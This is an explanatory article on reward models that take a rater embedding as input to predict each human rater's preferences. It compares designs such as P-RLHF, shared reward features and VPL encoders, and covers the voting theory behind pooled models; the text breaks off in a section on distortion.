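# Rater embeddings in reward models: predicting each rater's judgement instead of the average

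## How reward models are trained, and what happens when raters disagree

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human judgements of which answers are better, then use its scores to train the AI system. The people who make those judgements are called raters (or annotators, workers or labellers in some papers), and they often disagree. Most reward models can't represent this disagreement because they give each answer one score for all raters. A rater embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents one rater. A reward model that takes this embedding as an extra input can predict that rater's judgements.

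### From comparisons to a trained system

Training a reward model is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, until it tends to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers rely on comparisons because choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the company applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020.

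Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes how raters make these comparisons. The rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks a point on a scale, for example five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the gradations before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred. The preferred answer may still be bad or even incorrect, since the rater only judged it better than the other one.

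To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers to it, and y ≻ y′ means that the rater prefers y. The score of answer y is r(x, y). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

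Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

L(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ) )

N is the number of comparisons, Σᵢ is the sum over them, xᵢ is the prompt in comparison i, wᵢ is the answer that won and lᵢ is the answer that lost. If the model already scores the winner 3 points higher, that comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum. If it scores the loser 3 points higher, the comparison adds about 3.05, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

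The policy then trains against these scores. Its objective, as Liu, Shi and Sun give it, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, E is the average over prompts and over the answers the policy writes, and π₀ is the language model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and the positive number τ sets the price of moving. Without that second term the policy tends to drift towards odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers can also steer a system without retraining it, by generating several answers and showing the one that scores highest. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model altogether, but it rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and inherits the problem described next.

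### What happens to a disagreement

The loss does not depend on who made the choice. Even when the raw data include a rater identifier (usually an anonymous number), the developers drop it and train on everyone's judgements together, which gives a pooled reward model. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The average loss on that pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = p. The model therefore does best by matching the share of raters who prefer each answer. In the Google DeepMind paper *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues compare this to inventing a single user whose preferences are the population's average.

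Their example is a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that samples answers in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Sampling also does slightly worse overall, matching the user's preference in 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%, of cases, against 51% for the majority rule.

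Both of these unsatisfying options follow from the policy's training objective. If the original language model is equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy gives them odds of (51/49)^(1/τ). At τ = 1 this is proportional sampling. As τ shrinks, it approaches the majority rule, and at τ = 0.01 the odds are about 55 to 1. No setting of τ satisfies more than 51% of users, because the reward model doesn't account for which user is asking. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a game in which a player who must choose the answer before learning who the user is can do no better than the majority's share, while a player who learns this first can satisfy everyone if people's preferences are firm and known.

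Real pooled models can be more lopsided than this arithmetic implies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Raters diverged on 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The score gap was narrower on these pairs, but not by much, though in theory it should be small. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes pooled training as absorbing disagreement into a narrower margin. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores after the developers had merged the raters' labels. It scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called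 a tie.

Reward models can be overconfident on pairs that divide raters, partly because developers commonly replace several raters' labels with the majority vote before training. A three-to-two vote then looks the same as a unanimous one. But Zhang and colleagues also found this overconfidence in models trained on every individual label.

### Why raters disagree

The most obvious reason raters disagree is taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. The preferred amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%, respectively. Vague prompts played a part in about a fifth. For example, when a user asked the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server and the other printed its command prompt, and both are reasonable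 interpretations of the request. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the sorters agreed with each other only moderately, but they fit poorly with the usual treatment of disagreement as random noise.

Raters also use rating scales differently. In the PRISM dataset, people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) warn in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, found that some raters compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. Correcting for each rater's habits cut the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%, compared with one correction for everybody. Stretching or shifting a scale does not change which answer a rater puts first, but it matters when developers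 turn ratings into comparisons, because a rater who seldom leaves the middle of a five-point scale will produce a tie where another produces a clear win.

Carelessness is another source of disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models effort as a property of each rater that the company paying for the labels cannot observe, and notes that current practice often ignores it. Effort may also vary within one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion will give one whether or not they hold it. Such labels did not average out in the paper's data. Removing the most inconsistent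 raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Finally, some raters are wrong about the facts. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In one case, the user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and an answer gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows the subject will mark that answer down, but one who doesn't may like its confident tone.

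A pooled model cannot tell why raters disagree. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour answer A. Perhaps A is shorter, and 60% of raters like short answers while 40% like long ones. Perhaps four in five raters clicked at random, and all the attentive ones preferred A. Perhaps four in five gave both answers the same mark on a scale they use narrowly, a coin toss broke each tie, and the remaining raters preferred A. Or perhaps B contains a subtle mistake that 40% of raters missed. The model fits the same reward gap of about 0.41 in every case. Yet the developers should want to give different people different answers in the first case and give everyone A in the last.

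### Making the rater an input

The alternative is to replace r(x, y) with r(x, y, h), where h stands for the rater:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, h) = σ( r(x, y, h) − r(x, y′, h) )

This is a rater-conditioned reward model, and a rater embedding is one way to supply h. In the 51/49 case, it can score the first answer much higher than the second for one group of raters and much lower for the other, whereas the pooled model gives the same gap of 0.04 for everyone.

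One less ambitious change, which Liu, Shi and Sun review, gives each rater a reliability number β and multiplies the score gap between two answers by it, so that a careless rater's choices are modelled as closer to a coin toss. This accounts for carelessness but still assumes that all raters share one ranking of the answers. Another such change, which both *Diverging Preferences* and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* propose, is to predict a spread of scores for each answer. The spread can show that an answer is divisive, but not which raters favour it.

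Knowing which rater made each choice does not always reveal whether a disagreement comes from error or taste either. If a rater clicks at random, their other choices should fail to predict each new one, but a rater who makes the same factual mistake every time looks just like one with an unusual taste. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar problem with instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. In such cases, the researchers would rather fix the instructions than personalise the model.

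### Which datasets record who judged

Rater-conditioned training requires a rater identifier for each judgement. Barreto and colleagues consider this a minor requirement, since whoever collects the data already has the identifiers. However, public datasets often omit them, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few have the features needed for personalised preference learning.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Rater identifiers |
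|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 people | Yes |
| OpenAI summarisation comparisons | over 64,000 comparisons | OpenAI's labellers | Yes |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people | Yes |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 pairs | four raters per pair | Yes |
| HH (Anthropic) | 169,352 comparisons | 115 people | No |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | about 12,000 pairs | three to five raters per pair | No |

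PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and to a survey of the rater's background and values. In the summarisation data, the example record that OpenAI published has a "worker" field with an anonymous code. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that MultiPref has unique rater identifiers and HelpSteer2 has none. For HelpSteer2, it uses a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater, which adds noise. The UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets have no human raters to identify because, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), their makers used GPT-4 as the judge.

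Rater identifiers are more useful when each person gives many judgements and when several people judge the same thing. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report a median of 67 comparisons per rater in their Community Alignment dataset, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, whereas PRISM and HH have one rater per prompt. They also note that identifiers can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that raters are never shown. A grieving user who would like a religious reply can't show this by choosing between two secular ones, and language models write fairly similar answers by default. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security ahead of self-expression. For Community Alignment, the team therefore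 prompted a model to write several answers reflecting different values.

### What the laboratories have said

No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that the reward models behind its products take the rater as an input. Barreto and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but their paper proposes and tests a method rather than describing a product. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study of disagreement, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what good answers to a set of contentious prompts should do or avoid, and how much each point mattered to them. They published the individual criteria, including conflicting ones, but scored answers using the participants' average ratings.

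The companies' silence is weak evidence about what they do in private. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that even the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examined published training pipelines and found that the technical reports often gave only partial reasons, or none, for how developers chose raters and combined their judgements.

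## Ways to give a reward model the rater's identity

An identifier such as "rater 17" contains no information about what that rater likes. To compute r(x, y, h), developers have to turn the identifier h into numbers and decide where in the calculation to use them. Researchers have tried three main designs.

| Design | What belongs to one rater | What all raters share | What a new person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
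| Table of vectors | A vector that enters the model with the text | The language model and a generic vector | The generic vector |
| Shared features | One weight per feature | The features | Weights fitted to a few of their comparisons |
| Encoder | Only their past comparisons | The encoder and the scoring network | A vector computed from a few of their comparisons |

In the losses below, y is the answer that the rater preferred, y′ is the other answer, and w stands for weights.

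### A table with one vector per rater

The most direct approach is a table with one row of numbers per rater, which training fills in. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, use it in a framework they call P-RLHF. A language model begins by converting each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector. P-RLHF places the rater's embedding in front of these vectors, as if the prompt opened with a few extra words that appear only for that rater. The model processes the whole sequence, and its last layer outputs the score:

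r(x, y, h) = f( eₕ, x, y )

Here eₕ is the embedding of rater h, and f is the language model with its scoring layer. Because the embedding comes first, it can influence how the model processes every word after it. Training adjusts the embedding's values along with the model's other parameters, and nobody decides in advance what those values mean.

P-RLHF builds each embedding from two parts:

eₕ = e₀ + oₕ

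The generic vector e₀ is the same for everyone, while each rater h has their own offset oₕ. Li and colleagues suggest that e₀ can capture shared preferences, such as those for factual and safe answers. The offset then only needs to represent how rater h differs from the others.

The loss uses every comparison twice:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ α log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y′ᵢ, hᵢ) ) + (1 − α) log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ, 0) − r(xᵢ, y′ᵢ, 0) ) ]

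The term multiplied by α scores the two answers using the embedding of the rater who judged them. The other term scores them using only the generic vector (rater 0), as a pooled reward model would. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

The model also trains on each comparison without the rater's offset because the rater-specific term can't determine the generic vector e₀. Adding any vector to e₀ and subtracting it from every offset leaves all the raters' embeddings unchanged, so a model trained on the rater-specific term alone could fit every known rater well with an arbitrary generic vector. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in a test with simulated preferences. When they set α to 1, which leaves only the rater-specific term, accuracy for known raters rose slightly, but accuracy with the generic vector varied widely during training.

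A new person gets the generic vector, so without other information about them, P-RLHF treats them much as a pooled model would. If people have described themselves or their preferences in writing, the model can take that text as input alongside the embedding, which gives it some information about a newcomer. The newcomer's own comparisons have no effect until the developers train again. The developers could add a row for the person and fit only the new offset, but the offset affects the score through every layer of the language model, and a handful of comparisons is little evidence for setting thousands of numbers.

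A variant of P-RLHF reduces those thousands to a few by building every embedding from K shared vectors:

eₕ = wₕ₁v₁ + … + wₕₖvₖ

The vectors v₁ to vₖ are cluster centres, and each rater has K weights. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the rater belongs to a single cluster. Otherwise the rater is a blend of clusters. Sharing the vectors greatly reduces the number of parameters. If an embedding takes up ten tokens of 4,096 numbers each and there are 1,500 raters, separate embeddings need about 61 million numbers, while ten cluster centres with ten weights per rater need about 425,000. Every rater's comparisons also help train the shared vectors, which is useful when each person has given only a few. However, the developers must choose K, and setting it to the number of distinct tastes can work poorly. One of Li and colleagues' simulations had only two tastes, for longer and for shorter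 summaries, yet two clusters reached a pair accuracy of 73%, against 91% with five.

A new rater still has no weights of their own in this variant. PAL, a related method that stores each rater's weights over a set of prototype preferences, has the same problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of personalised reward models, addresses this by replacing PAL's stored weights with a small network that predicts them from a person's five most recent posts. A new rater can then get individual weights without comparing any answers, provided that their posts reveal what they like in an answer.

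Li and colleagues describe the reward model in an appendix. Their experiments apply the same embeddings to direct preference optimisation, so the policy takes the rater's embedding as an input. The appendix also describes a simpler option, close to the next design, in which the language model processes only the prompt and the answer, and the rater's embedding replaces the final scoring layer.

### Shared features with one set of weights per rater

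The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues keeps the rater out of the language model altogether. The language model outputs d numbers for each answer instead of one, and the rater's weights turn them into a score:

r(x, y, h) = φ(x, y) · wₕ = φ₁wₕ₁ + … + φ_d wₕ_d

The numbers φ₁ to φ_d are the answer's features, which are the same whoever is judging. Each rater has one weight per feature. A positive weight means that the rater likes the feature, a negative one that they dislike it, and a weight near zero that they don't care. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry model gives

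P(y ≻ y′ | x, h) = σ( (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) · wₕ )

and the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ( (φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)) · wₕ )

where h is the rater who judged comparison i. (The printed loss in the paper omits the sigmoid, but the Bradley-Terry model requires it.)

Training adjusts the features and the weights together. Suppose raters 3 and 8 keep choosing a certain kind of answer and rater 5 keeps rejecting it. The loss falls if some feature identifies that kind of answer and has positive weights for raters 3 and 8 and a negative weight for rater 5. The raters don't have to explain the preference or even be aware of it.

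For example, suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth. Answer y scores one point higher than answer y′ on brevity and one point lower on warmth, so the difference in features is (1, −1). Rater A has weights (2, 0.5) and mostly wants short answers, while rater B has weights (0.5, 2) and mostly wants warm ones.

| Whose weights | Weights | Score gap | Chance of preferring the brief answer |
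|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | (2, 0.5) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Rater B | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Average of A and B | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.25 − 1.25 = 0 | 0.5 |

The averaged weights predict no preference between the two answers, although A and B each have a clear one. Averaging does the most damage on pairs like this, where raters have to trade one feature for another. On other pairs it does no harm. For example, if one answer is a point briefer and a point warmer, all three sets of weights give a gap of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92.

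The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling A's weights to (4, 1) doubles the gap to 3 and raises the probability to 0.95. The weights therefore also encode the rater's reliability, which the previous section represented with the number β. A rater who cares about the same things as A but chooses carelessly would have smaller weights in the same proportion.

**Fitting a new person.** A newcomer has no weights yet, so Barreto and colleagues add a separate stage called adaptation. They freeze the features, ask the person to judge a few pairs, and fit only the weights. With the features frozen, the difference between two answers is a list of known numbers, Δ₁ to Δ_d, and the chance that the person picks the first answer is

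σ( Δ₁w₁ + … + Δ_d w_d )

This is the formula for logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. The measurements are the feature differences, the outcome is whether the person picked the first answer, and the coefficients are the person's weights. The formula has no constant term because swapping the two answers has to swap their probabilities.

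The loss in logistic regression is convex, so fitting the weights can't get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Training the features has no such guarantee, because the features and the weights multiply each other and the features come from a deep network. Fitting the weights also takes so little compute that, as Barreto and colleagues point out, it can happen locally, without the powerful computers that trained the features.

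A single step of this fitting is easy to do by hand. Suppose that rater C starts from the averaged weights (1.25, 1.25), sees the brief answer and the warm one, and picks the warm one. The model had given the brief answer a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5. With a step size of 1, gradient descent subtracts the error times the feature difference:

(1.25, 1.25) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.75, 1.75)

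The predicted chance that C prefers the brief answer in the same pair is now 0.27. The two weights still add up to 2.5, so the prediction for an answer that is both briefer and warmer stays at 0.92. C's choice gave no evidence about that sum. If every pair sets brevity against warmth, C could judge hundreds of pairs without revealing whether C likes both qualities or neither.

The choice of pairs therefore matters as much as their number. Other groups led by Shenfeld and Bose proposed the same architecture at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues credit Shenfeld's group with a more efficient way to select the pairs that a new person judges.

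The weights can overfit a small sample even when the loss is convex. With 30 comparisons and 32 features, some set of weights will usually reproduce all 30 choices. The loss then keeps falling as those weights grow and never reaches a minimum, so developers have to penalise large weights or stop training early. Even the best fit to 30 choices may predict the next one badly.

The features also set a limit, because no weights can capture a newcomer's taste if it depends on something the features don't measure. Adding features helps only up to a point, since a model with too many can become a separate reward model for each training rater, with features that may not suit anyone else. The model also needs the identifiers while it learns the features. In one of Barreto and colleagues' simulations, refitting only the last layer of a pooled model to each new person did no better than leaving the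 model unchanged. They acknowledge that making adaptation this simple moves the difficulty to training.

They also argue that linear weights should make the model easier to interpret, with each feature serving as a criterion that people use. That holds for features that developers add by hand, such as a measure of factuality. It is less certain for learned features, because different sets of features can produce exactly the same scores. For example, replacing brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference, and changing A's weights from (2, 0.5) to (1.25, 0.75), leaves every prediction for A unchanged. A learned feature may be a mixture like this, with no everyday name.

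### An encoder that infers the vector from past comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, neither store a vector for each rater nor fit one to each newcomer. Their method, VPL, trains a network called an encoder to compute the vector from comparisons that the person has already made:

z ~ q( z | Cₕ )

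r(x, y, h) = g( E(x, y), z )

Cₕ is a set of past comparisons by rater h, and z is the vector representing that rater. E(x, y) is a language model's representation of the prompt and the answer, and g is a small network that outputs the score. The symbol ~ means the model draws z at random from the distribution q.

For each past comparison, the language model turns each of the two answers, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors and the rater's choice into a summary of that comparison. An attention layer, which lets each summary influence how the model uses the others, merges all the summaries into a mean and a spread for every number in z. The model draws each number from a bell curve with that mean and spread. It then joins z to the representation of the new answer, and g computes the score. If Cₕ contains rater A's choices from the example above,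 z should take a value for which g gives high scores to brief answers.

For each rater, training gives some comparisons to the encoder and asks the model to predict another. The loss is

L = E[ −log σ( r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z) ) ] + KL( q(z | Cₕ) ‖ p(z) )

where E is the average over raters, comparisons and draws of z. The left-hand term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The prior p(z) is a distribution that is the same for everyone, typically a bell curve centred on zero. KL here measures how far a rater's distribution lies from the prior. The encoder lowers the total loss by moving a rater away from the centre only if doing so improves the predictions enough to cover the cost. Poddar and colleagues derive this loss as a bound on the exact probability of the raters' choices, which would require an average over every possible z and is too hard to compute.

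All raters share all the trained parameters, and the rater identifier only shows which comparisons belong together. A new rater needs no training or fitting. They judge a few pairs, and the encoder computes their vector in one pass. In Poddar and colleagues' language experiments, these pairs come from a fixed set, and each user judges two to eight of them, as in a survey. The researchers leave learning from choices people make in ordinary conversation to future work. They also found that the encoder needed more varied inputs as the datasets grew, so they repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same rater's past choices.

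The encoder outputs a spread as well as a mean, and the spread measures how uncertain the estimate of a rater's z still is. Poddar and colleagues use it to pick the questions whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most, which halved the number of questions needed in a simulated task.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, so VPL can produce large scores for one value of z and small ones for another. This complicates training one policy for many people. In some of their simulated control tasks, the researchers therefore replace the raw score with the average probability that an outcome would beat the others in the data, which keeps every rater's scores between 0 and 1.

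**When the model ignores the rater.** VPL can also fail without any obvious sign, through what researchers call posterior collapse. If g learns to ignore z, the encoder's output no longer affects the predictions, and the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every rater. The result is a pooled reward model with some unused parts. This state is hard to escape because using z doesn't improve the predictions while z contains no information, and adding information to z doesn't help while g ignores it.

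Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that g ignores z in VPL and suggest two causes. The first is that human choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so z is unstable during training and g learns to ignore it. The second is that the prompt and answer contain enough information for g to fit the choices fairly well without z.

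Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing every choice in a rater's history, which creates an imaginary rater with the opposite taste. In the brevity and warmth example, A's opposite would have weights (−2, −0.5). A working encoder moves the mean of z to roughly the opposite side of zero, while a collapsed one gives both raters the same z. Kim and Kim then add a penalty during training for encoders that ignore the reversal.

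*VISTA* (2026), a method that steers language models using values inferred from survey answers, uses the same remedy. Because an encoder shared by the whole population may represent a particular person poorly, *VISTA* treats its output as a first guess. It then freezes the network that makes the predictions and adjusts the person's mean for 100 steps to fit their answers. This is slower than using the encoder alone but fits the person more closely.

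*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a more basic failure in VPL and proposes an alternative that trains without rater identities. In two simulated robotics environments, VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers, and training broke down. The paper also calls this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical fault that developers would notice at once. The collapse Kim and Kim describe is harder to spot because the model still runs and may still score reasonably well on average.

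### What the designs of 2026 add

**Uncertainty about the rater.** Logistic regression produces a single list of weights whether it is fitted to three comparisons or three hundred, with no measure of how reliable those weights are. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) address this by combining an encoder with shared features. Their encoder turns each past comparison into a bell curve for the rater's position in a space of preferences, then multiplies the curves together. Comparisons with narrower curves count for more, and the combined curve narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each feature also has a bell curve in this space, and features whose curves are closer to the rater's get more weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so, unlike in Barreto and colleagues' model,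 no rater can have a negative weight on a feature.

The model also shrinks the score gap when the features disagree about a pair:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, h) = σ( m / √(1 + 0.39s²) )

Here m is the weighted average of the feature differences, and s² is their weighted variance. For a rater with weight 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and the same difference of (1, −1), m is 0.6 and s² is 0.64. The discount lowers the predicted chance of preferring the brief answer from 0.65 to 0.63, and its effect is larger when the features differ by more. One weakness is that two raters with the same weights get the same discount, even if one is known to value both qualities and the other's taste is mostly unknown.

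Once the language model has processed a new rater's comparisons, the encoder computes that rater's weights in 0.6 milliseconds. The methods that fit weights by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

**Sparse experts.** Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study a reward model with several scoring layers, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts:

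r(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + gₖ(x)rₖ(x, y)

This resembles the reward-feature formula, except that the weights g₁ to gₖ depend on the prompt instead of the rater. Training needs no rater identifiers. The loss for a comparison is −log Σₖ gₖ(x) σ( rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′) ), which averages the experts' predicted probabilities, not their scores. On its own, this loss produces experts that behave almost identically, so Wang and colleagues add three terms that encourage the model to use few experts on any one prompt, use all of them across the dataset, and keep their judgements uncorrelated. These terms lower ordinary pair accuracy by one to three points.

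To fit a new preference, developers freeze the experts and update only the router. With 50 comparisons, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same architecture without the extra terms. However, those comparisons represented attributes such as humour or scientific rigour, not a person's mixed tastes. On PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, although it fell for the versions without the extra terms. The experts also tend to specialise in subjects, such as cooking or mathematics, because the router's only input is the prompt. The model gives the same score for two raters who disagree about a recipe until developers fit a separate router for each.

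**Learned starting weights.** When a new rater has judged only a few pairs, the fitted weights depend heavily on the starting weights. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the reward-feature model's formula with just two features and learn the starting weights, w₀, which all raters share. In each training round, they take a small batch of raters and fit individual weights for each one by taking a single gradient step from w₀, like the step for rater C above, on 10% of that rater's comparisons. They then test those weights on the rater's other comparisons and adjust w₀ and the features to improve the predictions made after the step. The aim is a w₀ from which one step brings the weights close to each rater's own preferences, and this need not be the average of everyone's weights.

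On PRISM, which records real people's preferences, Cai and colleagues reached 64.9% pair accuracy for new raters when they fitted each person's weights from a learned starting point, and 63.1% without it. A pooled model reached 64.2%, so a rater-conditioned design can do worse than ignoring the rater if it handles scarce data badly.

During training, Cai and colleagues also give extra influence to raters whose choices the model still predicts badly after the step, so that it doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. Removing this feature lowered accuracy for new raters by 0.4 points. However, careless raters who click at random are also hard to predict, so the method gives them more influence too.

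## What theory says about pooling and about knowing the rater

Whether any of these designs is worth the trouble depends on how much information pooling loses and how much of it a model can recover by knowing the rater. Theory answers both questions fairly precisely, but the answers depend on assumptions that real data only partly meet.

### The voting rule inside a pooled model

With a single pair of answers, a pooled model can match the share of raters who prefer each one. With three or more answers it usually can't match every pair at once, because each answer gets only one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model then ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

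Suppose 60% of raters are in group 1 and 40% are in group 2, and each rater always picks the answer with the higher utility (a number for how much the rater values the answer).

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Answer A has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and to C. But everyone prefers B to C, so B has a higher Borda count than A. Fitting a pooled Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

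The reason lies in the training loss. At its minimum, changing any one score no longer helps, which requires for every answer a that

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b p(a ≻ b)

where the sums run over the other answers b, and p(a ≻ b) is the share of judgements that favour a. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it really gets. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score and ranking by Borda count give the same order.

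The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any score to any answer, a small penalty on large scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. The last assumption matters because A would rank first if the developers had never shown anyone answer C. The same statistics apply outside training, for example to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley-Terry model to the votes of many users.

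Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In effect, it replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the share of other answers that the rater ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with answers that don't.

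No training method can fix this using the same data. If low-income students gained only 1 point, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6 points, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average utility when disagreement is the same kind of random noise on every answer. They also warn that counting intensity gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

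Raters can also exploit the rule. If group 1 pretends to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A ranks first with 0.6.

Some disagreements leave a pooled model with no sensible ranking. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching each of these shares takes a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, but the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. The model therefore fits best when it gives all three answers the same score. A rater-conditioned model avoids this problem because each group's own ranking is consistent.

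Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same two-thirds cycle to argue that richer features can make a reward model worse. A model that can tell A from C runs into the cycle, but one that can't gives them equal scores and avoids it. In their tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total misfit was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. However, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the scoring layer is free to ignore them, so the trade-off must come from limits on the scoring layer or from limited data.

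### How much the average user can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the best possible average for every population, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets half the average utility it could have had.

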